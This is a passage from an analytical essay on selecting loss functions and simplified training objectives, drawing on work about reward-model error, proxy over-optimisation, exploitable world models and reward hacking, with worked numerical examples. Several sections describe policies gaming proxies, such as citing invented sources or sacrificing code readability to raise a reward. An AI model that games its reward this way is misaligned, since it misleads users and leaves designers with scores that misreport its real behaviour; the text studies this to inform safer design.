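Minimising squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood under Gaussian noise. Absolute error corresponds in the same way to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the Gaussian and makes large errors more common.

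Suppose five readings of a river's flow are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54. The single prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, 20, and the one that minimises absolute error is the median, 12. Squared error corresponds to a Gaussian model and absolute error to a Laplace model, each with two parameters, a centre and a spread. AIC is 46.5 for the Gaussian and 43.1 for the Laplace. The lower value is evidence for absolute error, but five readings are far too few to settle the question.

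Hodson, Over and colleagues (2022), in *How to select an objective function using information theory*, applied this method to about 14 million daily flow readings from 1,385 river gauges in the United States. They used one simple prediction model throughout, so the errors stayed the same, and compared ten objectives by how many bits each needed to describe them. Squared error needed 11.62 bits per reading and absolute error needed 9.49. The figure for absolute error fell to 6.95 when they took logarithms before computing it and treated days without flow as a separate state.

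The winning objective was more complicated than most of the others, with two parameters instead of one. With 14 million readings, AIC's penalty for an extra parameter is negligible. The winning objective beat the same objective without the separate state by only 0.09 bits, and Hodson and colleagues note that such comparisons can depend on the units of measurement. The much larger gap between squared error and the logarithmic losses doesn't have this problem. So the test can justify replacing a familiar simple loss with a more complicated one.

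Choosing a loss to match the noise also doesn't account for which errors matter. If underestimating a flood kills people and overestimating it wastes a day's work, the loss that best describes the noise may lead to bad decisions. Hodson and colleagues recommend fitting the model with the loss that suits the noise, then adjusting its predictions for their intended use. This keeps the factual claim separate from value judgments, but someone still has to make those judgments.

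Sterkenburg makes a similar distinction in *Values in Machine Learning*. He treats the choice of loss function as part of specifying what the learner should achieve, which comes before the question of how to generalise from data. He admits that the two are hard to separate in real systems. But if the loss function defines the goal, an argument about how best to reach a goal can't show that a simpler goal is better.

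### Learning a reward from few judgements

The argument for simplicity applies most directly to a reward that designers fit to human judgements. A reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer is a classifier, so Sterkenburg's guarantee covers its error rate on new comparisons.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length. The VC dimension of the class is then the number of features. At 95% confidence, the formula for the number of examples requires about sixty times as many comparisons for 500 features as for 5, given the same margin of error. A team with a few hundred comparisons may well predict new ones better with the 5 features, even if some of the features left out matter to people. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons, the 500 features would probably do better, as the fitted weights did for Dawes's patients.

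### When the policy changes the data

The guarantee covers new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. A reward model usually learns from answers that the base policy wrote, but training on the reward then changes the policy, by design, so that it writes different answers. Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Kevin Kelly raised a general version of this problem as an objection to arguments from prediction, since people act on their beliefs and their actions can alter the distribution that the beliefs came from.

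In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a learned reward can have a very low average error and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning its true reward falls far short of the best achievable. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best kind of answer is worth 0.9. One in a thousand of a policy's answers cites an invented source and is worth 0. The learned reward gives those answers a 1 and scores every other answer correctly. Its average error is 0.001, so it would look almost perfect when tested on new answers from that policy. But a policy that maximises the learned reward would cite an invented source every time, which would give it a true reward of 0 and a regret of 0.9.

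Fluri and colleagues also proved that a low enough error rules this out, provided the data cover every possibility. If every kind of answer makes up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error below 0.0001 keeps the regret below 0.1. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the frequency of the rarest answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and the required error is too small for any real reward model to achieve. The researchers found that the problem can persist even with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

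A simpler reward can help or hurt here. A weighted sum of five features can't give one rare kind of answer a high score unless the features themselves single it out, which would prevent some errors like the one in the example. But simple rewards also make errors when they extrapolate. If the longer answers that people judged were usually better, a reward for length would predict new judgements about similar answers fairly well. But a policy trained on that reward would write extremely long answers, because the reward keeps rising with length.

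Designers can collect new judgements on the trained policy's answers and fit the reward again. This would expose the invented sources if the judges checked them. But if the judges never check and simply prefer answers with more citations, collecting more judgements will only measure that preference more precisely. Dominitz and Manski describe problems like this, which do not shrink as the sample grows, using the example of election polls with response rates below 2%. Polling more people at the same response rate provides no information about those who don't respond. Solving such a problem takes a different kind of data or a credible assumption, and for the chatbot, somebody would have to look up the sources.

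## Simplified models in science compared with simplified objectives

Scientists also use simple models for reasons that have nothing to do with overfitting. Physicists treat planets as points and economists treat shoppers as perfectly informed, although everyone knows that both assumptions are false. This practice suggests a defence of simple objectives:

1. Scientists rightly use models that they know to be false.
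2. A simple objective is a false but usable model of what the designers want.
3. So designers may rightly use simple objectives.

The first premise is true of only some false models. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) mentions two that failed: Einstein's static universe and the mechanical ether that physicists once thought carried light. The argument therefore works only if whatever justifies the successful models also applies to simplified objectives.

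### What idealisation does in science

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood or omission that makes a scientific model usable or clear. The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), and *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) explains them with examples.

Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem to make it easier to solve. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance, but he had no vacuum, so he studied systems with as little resistance as possible and assumed bodies in a vacuum would behave in nearly the same way. The justification is practical, and it no longer applies once scientists can handle the full problem.

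Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and the model behind it assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the prediction, so there is no reason to include them.

In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several models that contradict one another. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three models because using them together gives better predictions than using any one alone.

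Each way of simplifying a scientific model has a counterpart in AI training. Some designers reward a coding agent for similarity to a reference patch because running the tests takes too long. Others reward passing the tests because they think correct behaviour matters most. A team could also train with several rewards that sometimes conflict.

### A puck on frictionless ice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of modelling an ice rink as frictionless. Suppose a player hits a puck at 20 metres per second along a 60-metre rink. Without friction, it arrives after 3 seconds. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.02 and nothing else slows the puck, it loses μg, or about 0.2 metres per second, every second. It arrives after 3.05 seconds, so the model's arrival time is wrong by about 1.5%.

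The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed that we should trust such a model only if a real system's behaviour gets closer to the ideal system's behaviour as the real system gets closer to the ideal. The puck's travel time meets this condition, since halving the friction roughly halves the error. But the condition fails when we ask whether a puck on an endless rink ever stops, because even the slightest friction eventually stops a puck that would otherwise slide forever.

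The model also fails badly if someone uses it to find the gentlest shot that reaches the far end. In the model, any speed above zero is enough, but with friction the puck needs 4.85 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it stops after about 2.5 metres. Searching for the gentlest shot favours slow shots, where ignoring friction matters most.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of leaves on a tree, whose positions we can predict by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight, even though leaves have no intentions. By the same reasoning, designers should judge a reward by the behaviour it produces, not by how closely it resembles what they want.

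Friedman's advice is sensible for judging a finished system, but it requires a measure of success. An economist can compare a predicted price with the actual one, whereas a designer has to compare the agent's behaviour with the true objective, a comparison the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Alan Musgrave replied to Friedman in 1981 that an assumption such as "there is no friction" often stands for the true claim that friction is too small to matter for the purpose at hand. He called these negligibility assumptions. If he is right, scientists accept many idealisations because they have evidence that what they leave out is negligible. The corresponding claim about the coding agent is that leaving readability out of the reward makes little difference to the value of its patches. That claim also needs evidence, but the maintainers in METR's study often rejected patches for poor style.

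In another objection, Daniel Hausman argued in 1992 that a theory's assumptions matter when economists apply it to new cases. He compared the theory to a used car. A test drive is useful evidence, but a sensible buyer also looks under the hood, especially if they plan to drive the car in conditions the test didn't cover. A proxy's assumptions matter too, because training changes the outputs it has to score.

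### Knowing which parts to ignore

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled a city as a checkerboard where people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The board becomes segregated even if everyone's preference for similar neighbours is weak. Sullivan points out in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that moving costs nothing in this model and that there is no institutional racism. On one account Sullivan discusses, researchers translate the result into a weaker claim, that a city whose residents have such a preference is susceptible to segregation. Researchers don't conclude that real people move for free or that every city must become segregated.

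Suppose a computer program searches Schelling's model for the cheapest way to keep a city integrated. Since moves are free in the model, the program might recommend rehousing everyone each week. Assuming free moves doesn't undermine the model's explanation of segregation, but it ruins the plan, because the search relies on that assumption as much as on the residents' preferences. Training on a proxy has the same problem because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that does so only because the proxy is simplified.

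Some philosophers doubt that scientists can always separate the true parts of a model from the false ones, but scientists can still limit what they conclude from it. Rohwer and Rice discuss the Hawk-Dove game, a biological model in which animals compete for a resource by either fighting or giving way. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 10, the population is stable when one fifth of the animals are fighters. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Biologists use it to show that selection on individuals *could* produce restraint in combat, which doesn't require the model to describe any actual species. A reward can't serve only to show what is possible, because it shapes what an actual system does.

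### Whether to correct the model or the world

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the list but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should replace the margarine with butter. If the detective wrote down butter, the detective should correct the record. A scientific model is like the record and an objective is like the list. When an agent's behaviour doesn't match its objective, training changes the behaviour.

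However, a proxy can fail to match what the designers want, just as a shopping list can leave out milk that the household needs. A reward model that predicts human judgements is also a model in the ordinary scientific sense. But training doesn't check whether the proxy matches what the designers want. Maintainers can complain about unreadable patches for months, and the agent will get the same reward for them until somebody changes the proxy.

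### Putting back what the model left out

Physicists can often remove an idealisation when they need more accuracy. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom has an electron orbiting a fixed nucleus, as if the nucleus were infinitely heavy. In this model, a certain ratio between the spectra of ionised helium and hydrogen is exactly 4, but the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler pointed out that measurements gave 4.0016. Bohr recalculated with a nucleus that could move and got 4.0016. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, which explained why some spectral lines are split into finer ones.

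Designers can do this only for omissions they can detect. Fowler could tell from precise measurements that something was wrong. Nobody can measure readability that precisely, and a security flaw in a patch may go unnoticed for years.

However, Luo and Chua discuss critics who think some scientific idealisations are permanent. Angela Potochnik, for example, argues that scientists often make no attempt to remove them. Luo and Chua reply that scientists can check a model without a complete account of reality. Sommerfeld's version of the atomic model still left out the proton's internal structure, but comparing it with Bohr's showed that Bohr's results hold approximately for electrons moving much slower than light. This supports the case for proxies, since it suggests that designers can check a reward without a complete statement of human values. They may need only a somewhat better measure,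 such as maintainers' reviews of a sample of patches.

### When people respond to the model

Unlike pucks, which aren't affected by theories about them, people react to economic policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now called the Lucas critique, that governments couldn't safely choose policies using patterns in past data, because a new policy would change people's expectations and so change the patterns.

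Suppose unemployment is 6% minus half a point for every point of inflation above what people expect. As long as they expect 2% inflation, the data fit the formula

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that relied on this formula would expect 8% inflation to reduce unemployment to 3%. Unemployment would fall to 3% at first, but once people expected 8% inflation, it would return to 6% and inflation would still be high.

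Goodhart's law describes a similar failure when designers train on a score. This doesn't distinguish objectives from models, though, because the models Lucas criticised failed when governments used them to choose policies.

### Margins, tests and judgement

Engineers routinely use simplified models to optimise designs for bridges and other structures, and most of those structures are sound. They also add safety margins and test prototypes. A defender of simple objectives can reasonably ask why AI designers shouldn't do the same.

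A safety margin can cover a wrong value for something in the model, but it may do nothing about a missing factor. Suppose engineers are building a machine to send pucks across the rink. They estimate μ at 0.02, which gives a minimum speed of 4.85 metres per second, and add 50% to be safe. The puck will then reach the far end even if μ is as high as 0.045. But if they had used the frictionless model, the minimum speed would be zero, and adding 50% would leave it at zero. Likewise, requiring a coding agent to pass more tests doesn't protect the readability of its code. Testing a prototype can reveal a missing factor, and the equivalent for a coding agent is to have people examine its patches after training.

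Another reply is that people can use a proxy with judgement, as scientists use a model. Boge discusses the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. Biologists want to know which forces determine a protein's shape, how it folds so quickly and how to predict the shape from the protein's sequence. AlphaFold2's loss covers only prediction. Boge argues that such a mismatch between the loss and researchers' goals is not very worrying when they accept it knowingly, but is a serious problem when they haven't noticed it. Biologists can use AlphaFold2's predictions and still look elsewhere for an explanation of folding.

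People exercise that kind of judgement after training, when they decide what to do with each prediction. It gives much less protection if the trained system is an agent that acts before anyone looks at its decisions.

### Predictive models that fail under optimisation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines agents that plan using a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to their actions. The reward can be entirely correct here, and only the predictions are wrong. The paper calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

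J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. An agent that trusted the model would prefer the policy that is actually worse. This adapts an earlier definition of hackable rewards, replacing the two reward functions with two world models.

The frictionless rink model is exploitable in this sense. Suppose a shot earns 1 for reaching the far end, minus 0.01 for each metre per second of speed. In the model, a shot at 1 metre per second earns 0.99 and a shot at 6 metres per second earns 0.94. On a real rink, friction stops the slow shot before the far end, so it earns −0.01, while the fast shot still earns 0.94.

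The paper proves that nearly every imperfect world model is exploitable if the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy has the same value, either in reality or according to the model. If some small change to a policy raises the true value and lowers the model's value, or the reverse, then the policies before and after the change are the pair in the definition of exploitability. If no small change does this, the two values rise and fall together everywhere, and the paper proves that they then rank all policies identically. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

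These reversals may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find them. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the probability of any outcome of a single step, and let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step. The model and reality are then certain not to disagree about any two policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon is at most

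H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. So planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate. This fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that agents with little data do better with short horizons.

The results show that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, predictive models have much the same weakness as simplified rewards. Models are worse when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, because mild conditions guarantee that some simplified reward never reverses the true ranking of those policies but do not guarantee the same for world models. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much in practice.

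The main contrast may therefore be between interpreting and optimising, more than between models and goals. A physicist can use the frictionless model safely by applying it only to fast shots. A program that searches the same model for the gentlest shot gets a useless answer, even though its goal is correct.

### Why simplicity cannot reveal what people want

Models and objectives still differ in the evidence that people can have for them. Physicists discover laws by making observations and choosing the simplest explanation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that designers can't discover what people want in this way, however much behaviour they observe.

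They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation. Suppose Anna sets her alarm for six every evening, then switches it off each morning and sleeps until eight. At least four explanations fit:

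- Anna wants to get up at six, but gives in to tiredness.
- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does in each situation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what the first explanation supposes, and her planner reverses every reward before acting on it as the first planner would.

Watching Anna for longer won't help us distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. So Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether we can use simplicity to choose between them. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

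Given a program for any explanation that fits, we can compute Anna's behaviour by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that behaviour into the second or third explanation, so these two need be only slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The fourth adds only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as long as the first, and we can't distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite by preferring shorter programs.

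Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the second and third, but they don't prove this. A sensible explanation has to specify Anna's biases in detail, and people disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation the shortest.

In physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. The explanations of Anna's behaviour also predict equally well, so the overfitting argument for simplicity doesn't favour any of them. But they imply very different ways of helping her. An assistant that accepted the first would try to wake her at six, while one that accepted the fourth would try to keep her asleep.

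People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for machines to make these judgments too. Designers who fit a reward model to human comparisons already assume that people tend to choose the answer they think is better. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the comparisons can't establish it.

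### What survives of the analogy

The analogy shows that simplifying an objective doesn't by itself make it illegitimate. But scientists need evidence that a false model is good enough for a particular use, and designers need the same for a simplified objective. A physicist can ignore friction for a fast shot after calculating that it adds only 0.05 seconds. A designer can leave readability out of a reward after checking that the trained agent's patches are still readable, but has to check again after more training.

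Weisberg's three practices don't transfer equally well to reward design. Simplifying for tractability transfers if the designers know what they have left out and can replace the reward when a better one becomes feasible. Isolating the main factor is riskier because training on that factor can change the factors that the reward omits, whereas relying on Boyle's law doesn't make collisions between molecules more important.

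The scientific practice of using several incompatible models partly carries over to AI training. Forecasters can be less confident when their models disagree, and designers can stop training or ask people to judge when their rewards disagree. But this doesn't protect against errors that all the rewards share. If none of the rewards penalises invented sources, an answer full of invented sources can score highly on all of them.

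## What happens to the things a simplified objective leaves out

When a reward leaves out something people value, a system can often score higher by sacrificing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising will sacrifice as much of the omitted thing as possible. How much harm this does depends on what the system gains in exchange, where it started and how far it optimises.

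### Giving up whatever does not count

In their model, the state of the world is a list of features. People want more of every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them. Every feature uses up limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value.

The example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use revenue plus engagement as a proxy.

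Suppose every minimum is zero and the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. A system that fully maximises the proxy ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, a total of about 14.1. An even split, with 5 of each, would have totalled 20.

When a system has maximised the proxy, every feature the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Suppose diversity, one of these features, were still above its minimum. The system could reduce diversity slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue. This would increase the proxy, so the system could not already have maximised it. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

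The proof requires that features compete for resources and that the proxy always rises when a counted feature increases. Neither condition is certain to hold for the coding agent. Clean code may help it pass the tests, in which case readability doesn't compete with passing. The all-or-nothing test reward also stops rising once every test passes, so the agent then gains nothing by making its code worse. It might still sacrifice readability to pass a difficult test, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will make its code as unreadable as possible.

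Neth points out that the same proof covers correlated proxies, because it doesn't require people to value what the proxy measures. If people want only x and the proxy is y, fully optimising y pushes x to its minimum whenever the two compete for resources. This is one explanation of why the correlation between x and y can disappear once a system optimises for y.

### When the losses outweigh the gains

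Driving a feature to its minimum isn't necessarily bad, since the gains elsewhere might be worth more. Neth uses a small example to examine this. There are two features, say happiness x and beauty y, and their true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The true value is highest, at 6.64, when x and y both equal log₂ 10, or about 3.32. Maximizing a proxy that includes only x gives x = log₂ 19 and y = 0, where the true value is 4.25.

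Suppose the system starts at (3, 3), where resources are left over. It might first use those to raise x and then begin trading y away:

| State | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No resources left over | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| After giving up 1 of y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After giving up 2 of y | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true value rises at first, but giving up the last 2 points of y raises x by only a quarter of a point. Overall, optimising the proxy lowers the true value by 1.75. A system that starts at (2, 2) ends at the same point and gains 0.25, although it could have gained 2 by stopping at (4, 2).

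Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed compactness as a condition meant to guarantee that every subset proxy causes harm. It requires that, for any level of true value v, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least v form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the resources or bring the true value below v. The condition does not account for the features' minimums.

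Neth's example meets the compactness condition. If x + y must be at least 4, then y can't fall below about −0.32, because x can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32. Compactness would fail if the constraint were x + y ≤ 5 and the true value were x + 2y. The system could then lower x without limit, and each point of x it gave up would allow another point of y, which is worth twice as much. In that case, a proxy that counted only y would lead to the true optimum.

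Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any subset proxy can make the true value arbitrarily low. That is, for any level v and any feature the proxy omits, full optimisation brings the true value down to v or less if that feature's minimum is low enough. In the happiness example, if beauty could fall to −10, the proxy's optimum would have a true value of about −5.7.

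One of Neth's two criticisms of this condition is that it doesn't show that a proxy does harm in the actual world, where the minimums may not be low enough. The example satisfies compactness, yet a system that starts at (2, 2) ends above its starting value of 4, because beauty stops falling at 0. If beauty could fall to −1, the system would end at 3.29, below where it started.

He also objects that compactness rules out any true value with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states as before, and the proxy still leads from (3, 3) to a worse state. But compactness now fails, because even states with arbitrarily low beauty are worth at least 0. A condition meant to explain the harm shouldn't depend on which of these two scales we use.

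### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. The example satisfies this condition because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. The proxy's optimum has every unmentioned feature at its minimum, so it can't have the highest true value, and the proxy fails the same-optimum standard.

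That doesn't prove that the proxy makes things worse than they were. Minimal Balance holds whether the system starts at (2, 2) or (3, 3), and a system that starts at (2, 2) gains.

Actual Balance depends on the starting state. It requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. With no beauty, the best achievable value is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. When Actual Balance holds, full optimisation must leave things worse than at the start, so the proxy fails the improvement standard.

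This condition already contains most of the conclusion it is meant to support. If any state without beauty is worse than the present, and the proxy leads to a state without beauty, then the proxy makes things worse. The condition is still useful because designers can use it to decide what to check. For the coding agent, they would ask whether any improvement in passing tests could make up for completely unreadable code.

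A proxy can also do harm when Actual Balance fails. For example, when a proxy counts several features, a good state without beauty might exist, but bad weights on those features could lead to a different state that is worse than the starting one.

Both conditions require less of the true objective than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so people can accept either without believing that value has exact numerical units. But neither implies anything about how quickly the harm arrives. Neth accepts this limitation, but adds that it would be foolish to count on the harm arriving only after we are all dead.

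### When a better objective is worth paying for

To compare a proxy with the alternatives, designers do need numerical units. Neth defines two measures of loss, where s₀ is the starting state, s* is the proxy's optimum and u is the true value:

- ideal proxy loss = the highest achievable u − u(s*)
- actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

In the example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, wherever the system starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the system starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, if it starts at (2, 2).

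If finding and maximising the true objective uses up c units of value, doing so beats the proxy when c is less than the ideal loss. But designers can also leave things as they are, which can change the decision. If c is 2, the true objective gives 6.64 − 2, or 4.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25. However, a designer who starts at (3, 3) already has 6 and is better off doing neither. From that starting point, the true objective is worth pursuing only if c is less than 0.64.

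If the system starts at (2, 2) and c is 3, the proxy gives 4.25, doing nothing gives 4 and paying gives 3.64. The proxy is therefore the best choice and meets the worth-the-cost standard, even though its optimum is far from the true one.

The actual loss is much easier to estimate than the ideal loss. Maintainers could review a sample of patches from before and after training to see roughly how much better or worse the agent has become. Estimating the ideal loss requires some idea of how good the agent could have been with a perfect objective. These calculations assume that training reaches the proxy's optimum, and stopping earlier can turn a loss into a gain.

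### Protecting the unmentioned features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the system hold every unmentioned feature constant. If beauty must stay at 3, a system that starts at (3, 3) can raise happiness to 3.58 but no further, and the whole increase is a true gain. This is difficult because the system has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

Another possibility is to keep changing the proxy. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources used. At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness. Designers could make beauty the proxy, let the system trade happiness for beauty, and stop it when the two are equally sensitive, at 3.32 each. They prove that building proxies from the currently most sensitive features leads to improvement if people update the proxies often enough and the system doesn't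 waste resources. If the system can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and the best available guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He thinks it is more realistic to assume people can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, though even this can be hard when harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

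### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does not involve resources. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. The definition of an exploitable world model has the same form, with two models in place of two rewards.

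Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. When one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, the gap is at least 1, so counting the kitchen, which is worth 1, can't reverse the order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

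If all the rooms are equally valuable, the designers can therefore leave out one room but not two, however large the house is, because two omitted rooms together are worth more than one counted room. Real objectives usually omit many things, and many minor omissions can together be worth more than a feature that the proxy counts.

Simplifying the weights can also go wrong. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth only 2.5.

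### What the theorem covers

Even the successful simplifications fail if the robot can choose rooms at random. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has expected proxy and true rewards of 0.5 each. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

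The proxy can rise while the true reward falls wherever the robot can freely adjust its probabilities of cleaning each room. Raising the chance of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lowering the chance of cleaning the kitchen by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. A proxy that left out a room worth only 0.01 would have the same problem, because the robot could raise the chance of cleaning the attic by an even smaller amount.

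Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every available policy the same value. The theorem applies if the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. This condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of all nearly deterministic policies, and the set of all policies within some margin of the best, so designers can't avoid the result just by training the system well.

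The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of its visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If two such sums have weights that differ in a way that affects how they rank policies, some small change in the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues mention only the case where one reward is constant in their abstract, so anyone who quotes the theorem from the abstract will misstate it. For example, doubling every true reward gives a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable.

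There is an exception for finite sets of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms. Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that any finite set with at least two different patterns of visit counts allows an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on one line. Any proxy must then rank the policies as the true reward does, reverse that order or score them equally, so no such unhackable proxy exists.

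The corrected exception guarantees that some simplified proxy is safe, but not that it is simple to state or that designers can find it. That proxy may also simplify very little. Skalse and colleagues examined a tiny environment with four deterministic policies and found that a reward could order them in 12 ways. For each ordering, a simplified reward could treat exactly one pair of policies as equal, and treating any more as equal made the reward constant. A neural network that outputs probabilities usually has a continuous range of policies, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

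### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

Under the theorem, almost every proxy is hackable, so hackability is little help in deciding whether to use one. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. As with exploitable world models, the reversals may be tiny, or training may never find them.

The definition also counts reversals that few people would worry about. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. That policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which makes the pair of reward functions hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. Either change would require assumptions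 about training that aren't part of their theorem.

Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The researchers chose these proxies to study the problem, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail.

A policy can also fall short of the best and still be a great improvement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise theoretical work that measures results only against the best achievable value. They propose comparing an agent with the baseline value, which is what people could expect if nobody deployed the agent, so an agent that performs below the baseline does harm.

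This differs slightly from Neth's loss, which compares the outcome with the starting state. Suppose the starting state is (2, 2), worth 4, and people would have raised the value to 5 without the system. A system that raises it only to 4.25 improves on the starting state but is worse than having no system.

Marklund and colleagues need a second reference point to measure how bad an outcome is, because even knocking over a vase puts a robot below the baseline. They use the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which they call the orthogonal value. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution over events that takes the shortest computer program to describe, chosen independently of what people want. In the building game Minecraft, such a distribution might fill the world with random blocks or only air. A player who had spent years building a city would lose all of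 it, but the result would still be better than one designed to horrify them.

Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a degree η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, the state of the world is a position on a grid with one very good place and one very bad one. People have already moved the state near the good place and tend to keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved 7 would do harm, but only to a degree of about 0.1, while one that achieved 3.9 would lose half the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values.

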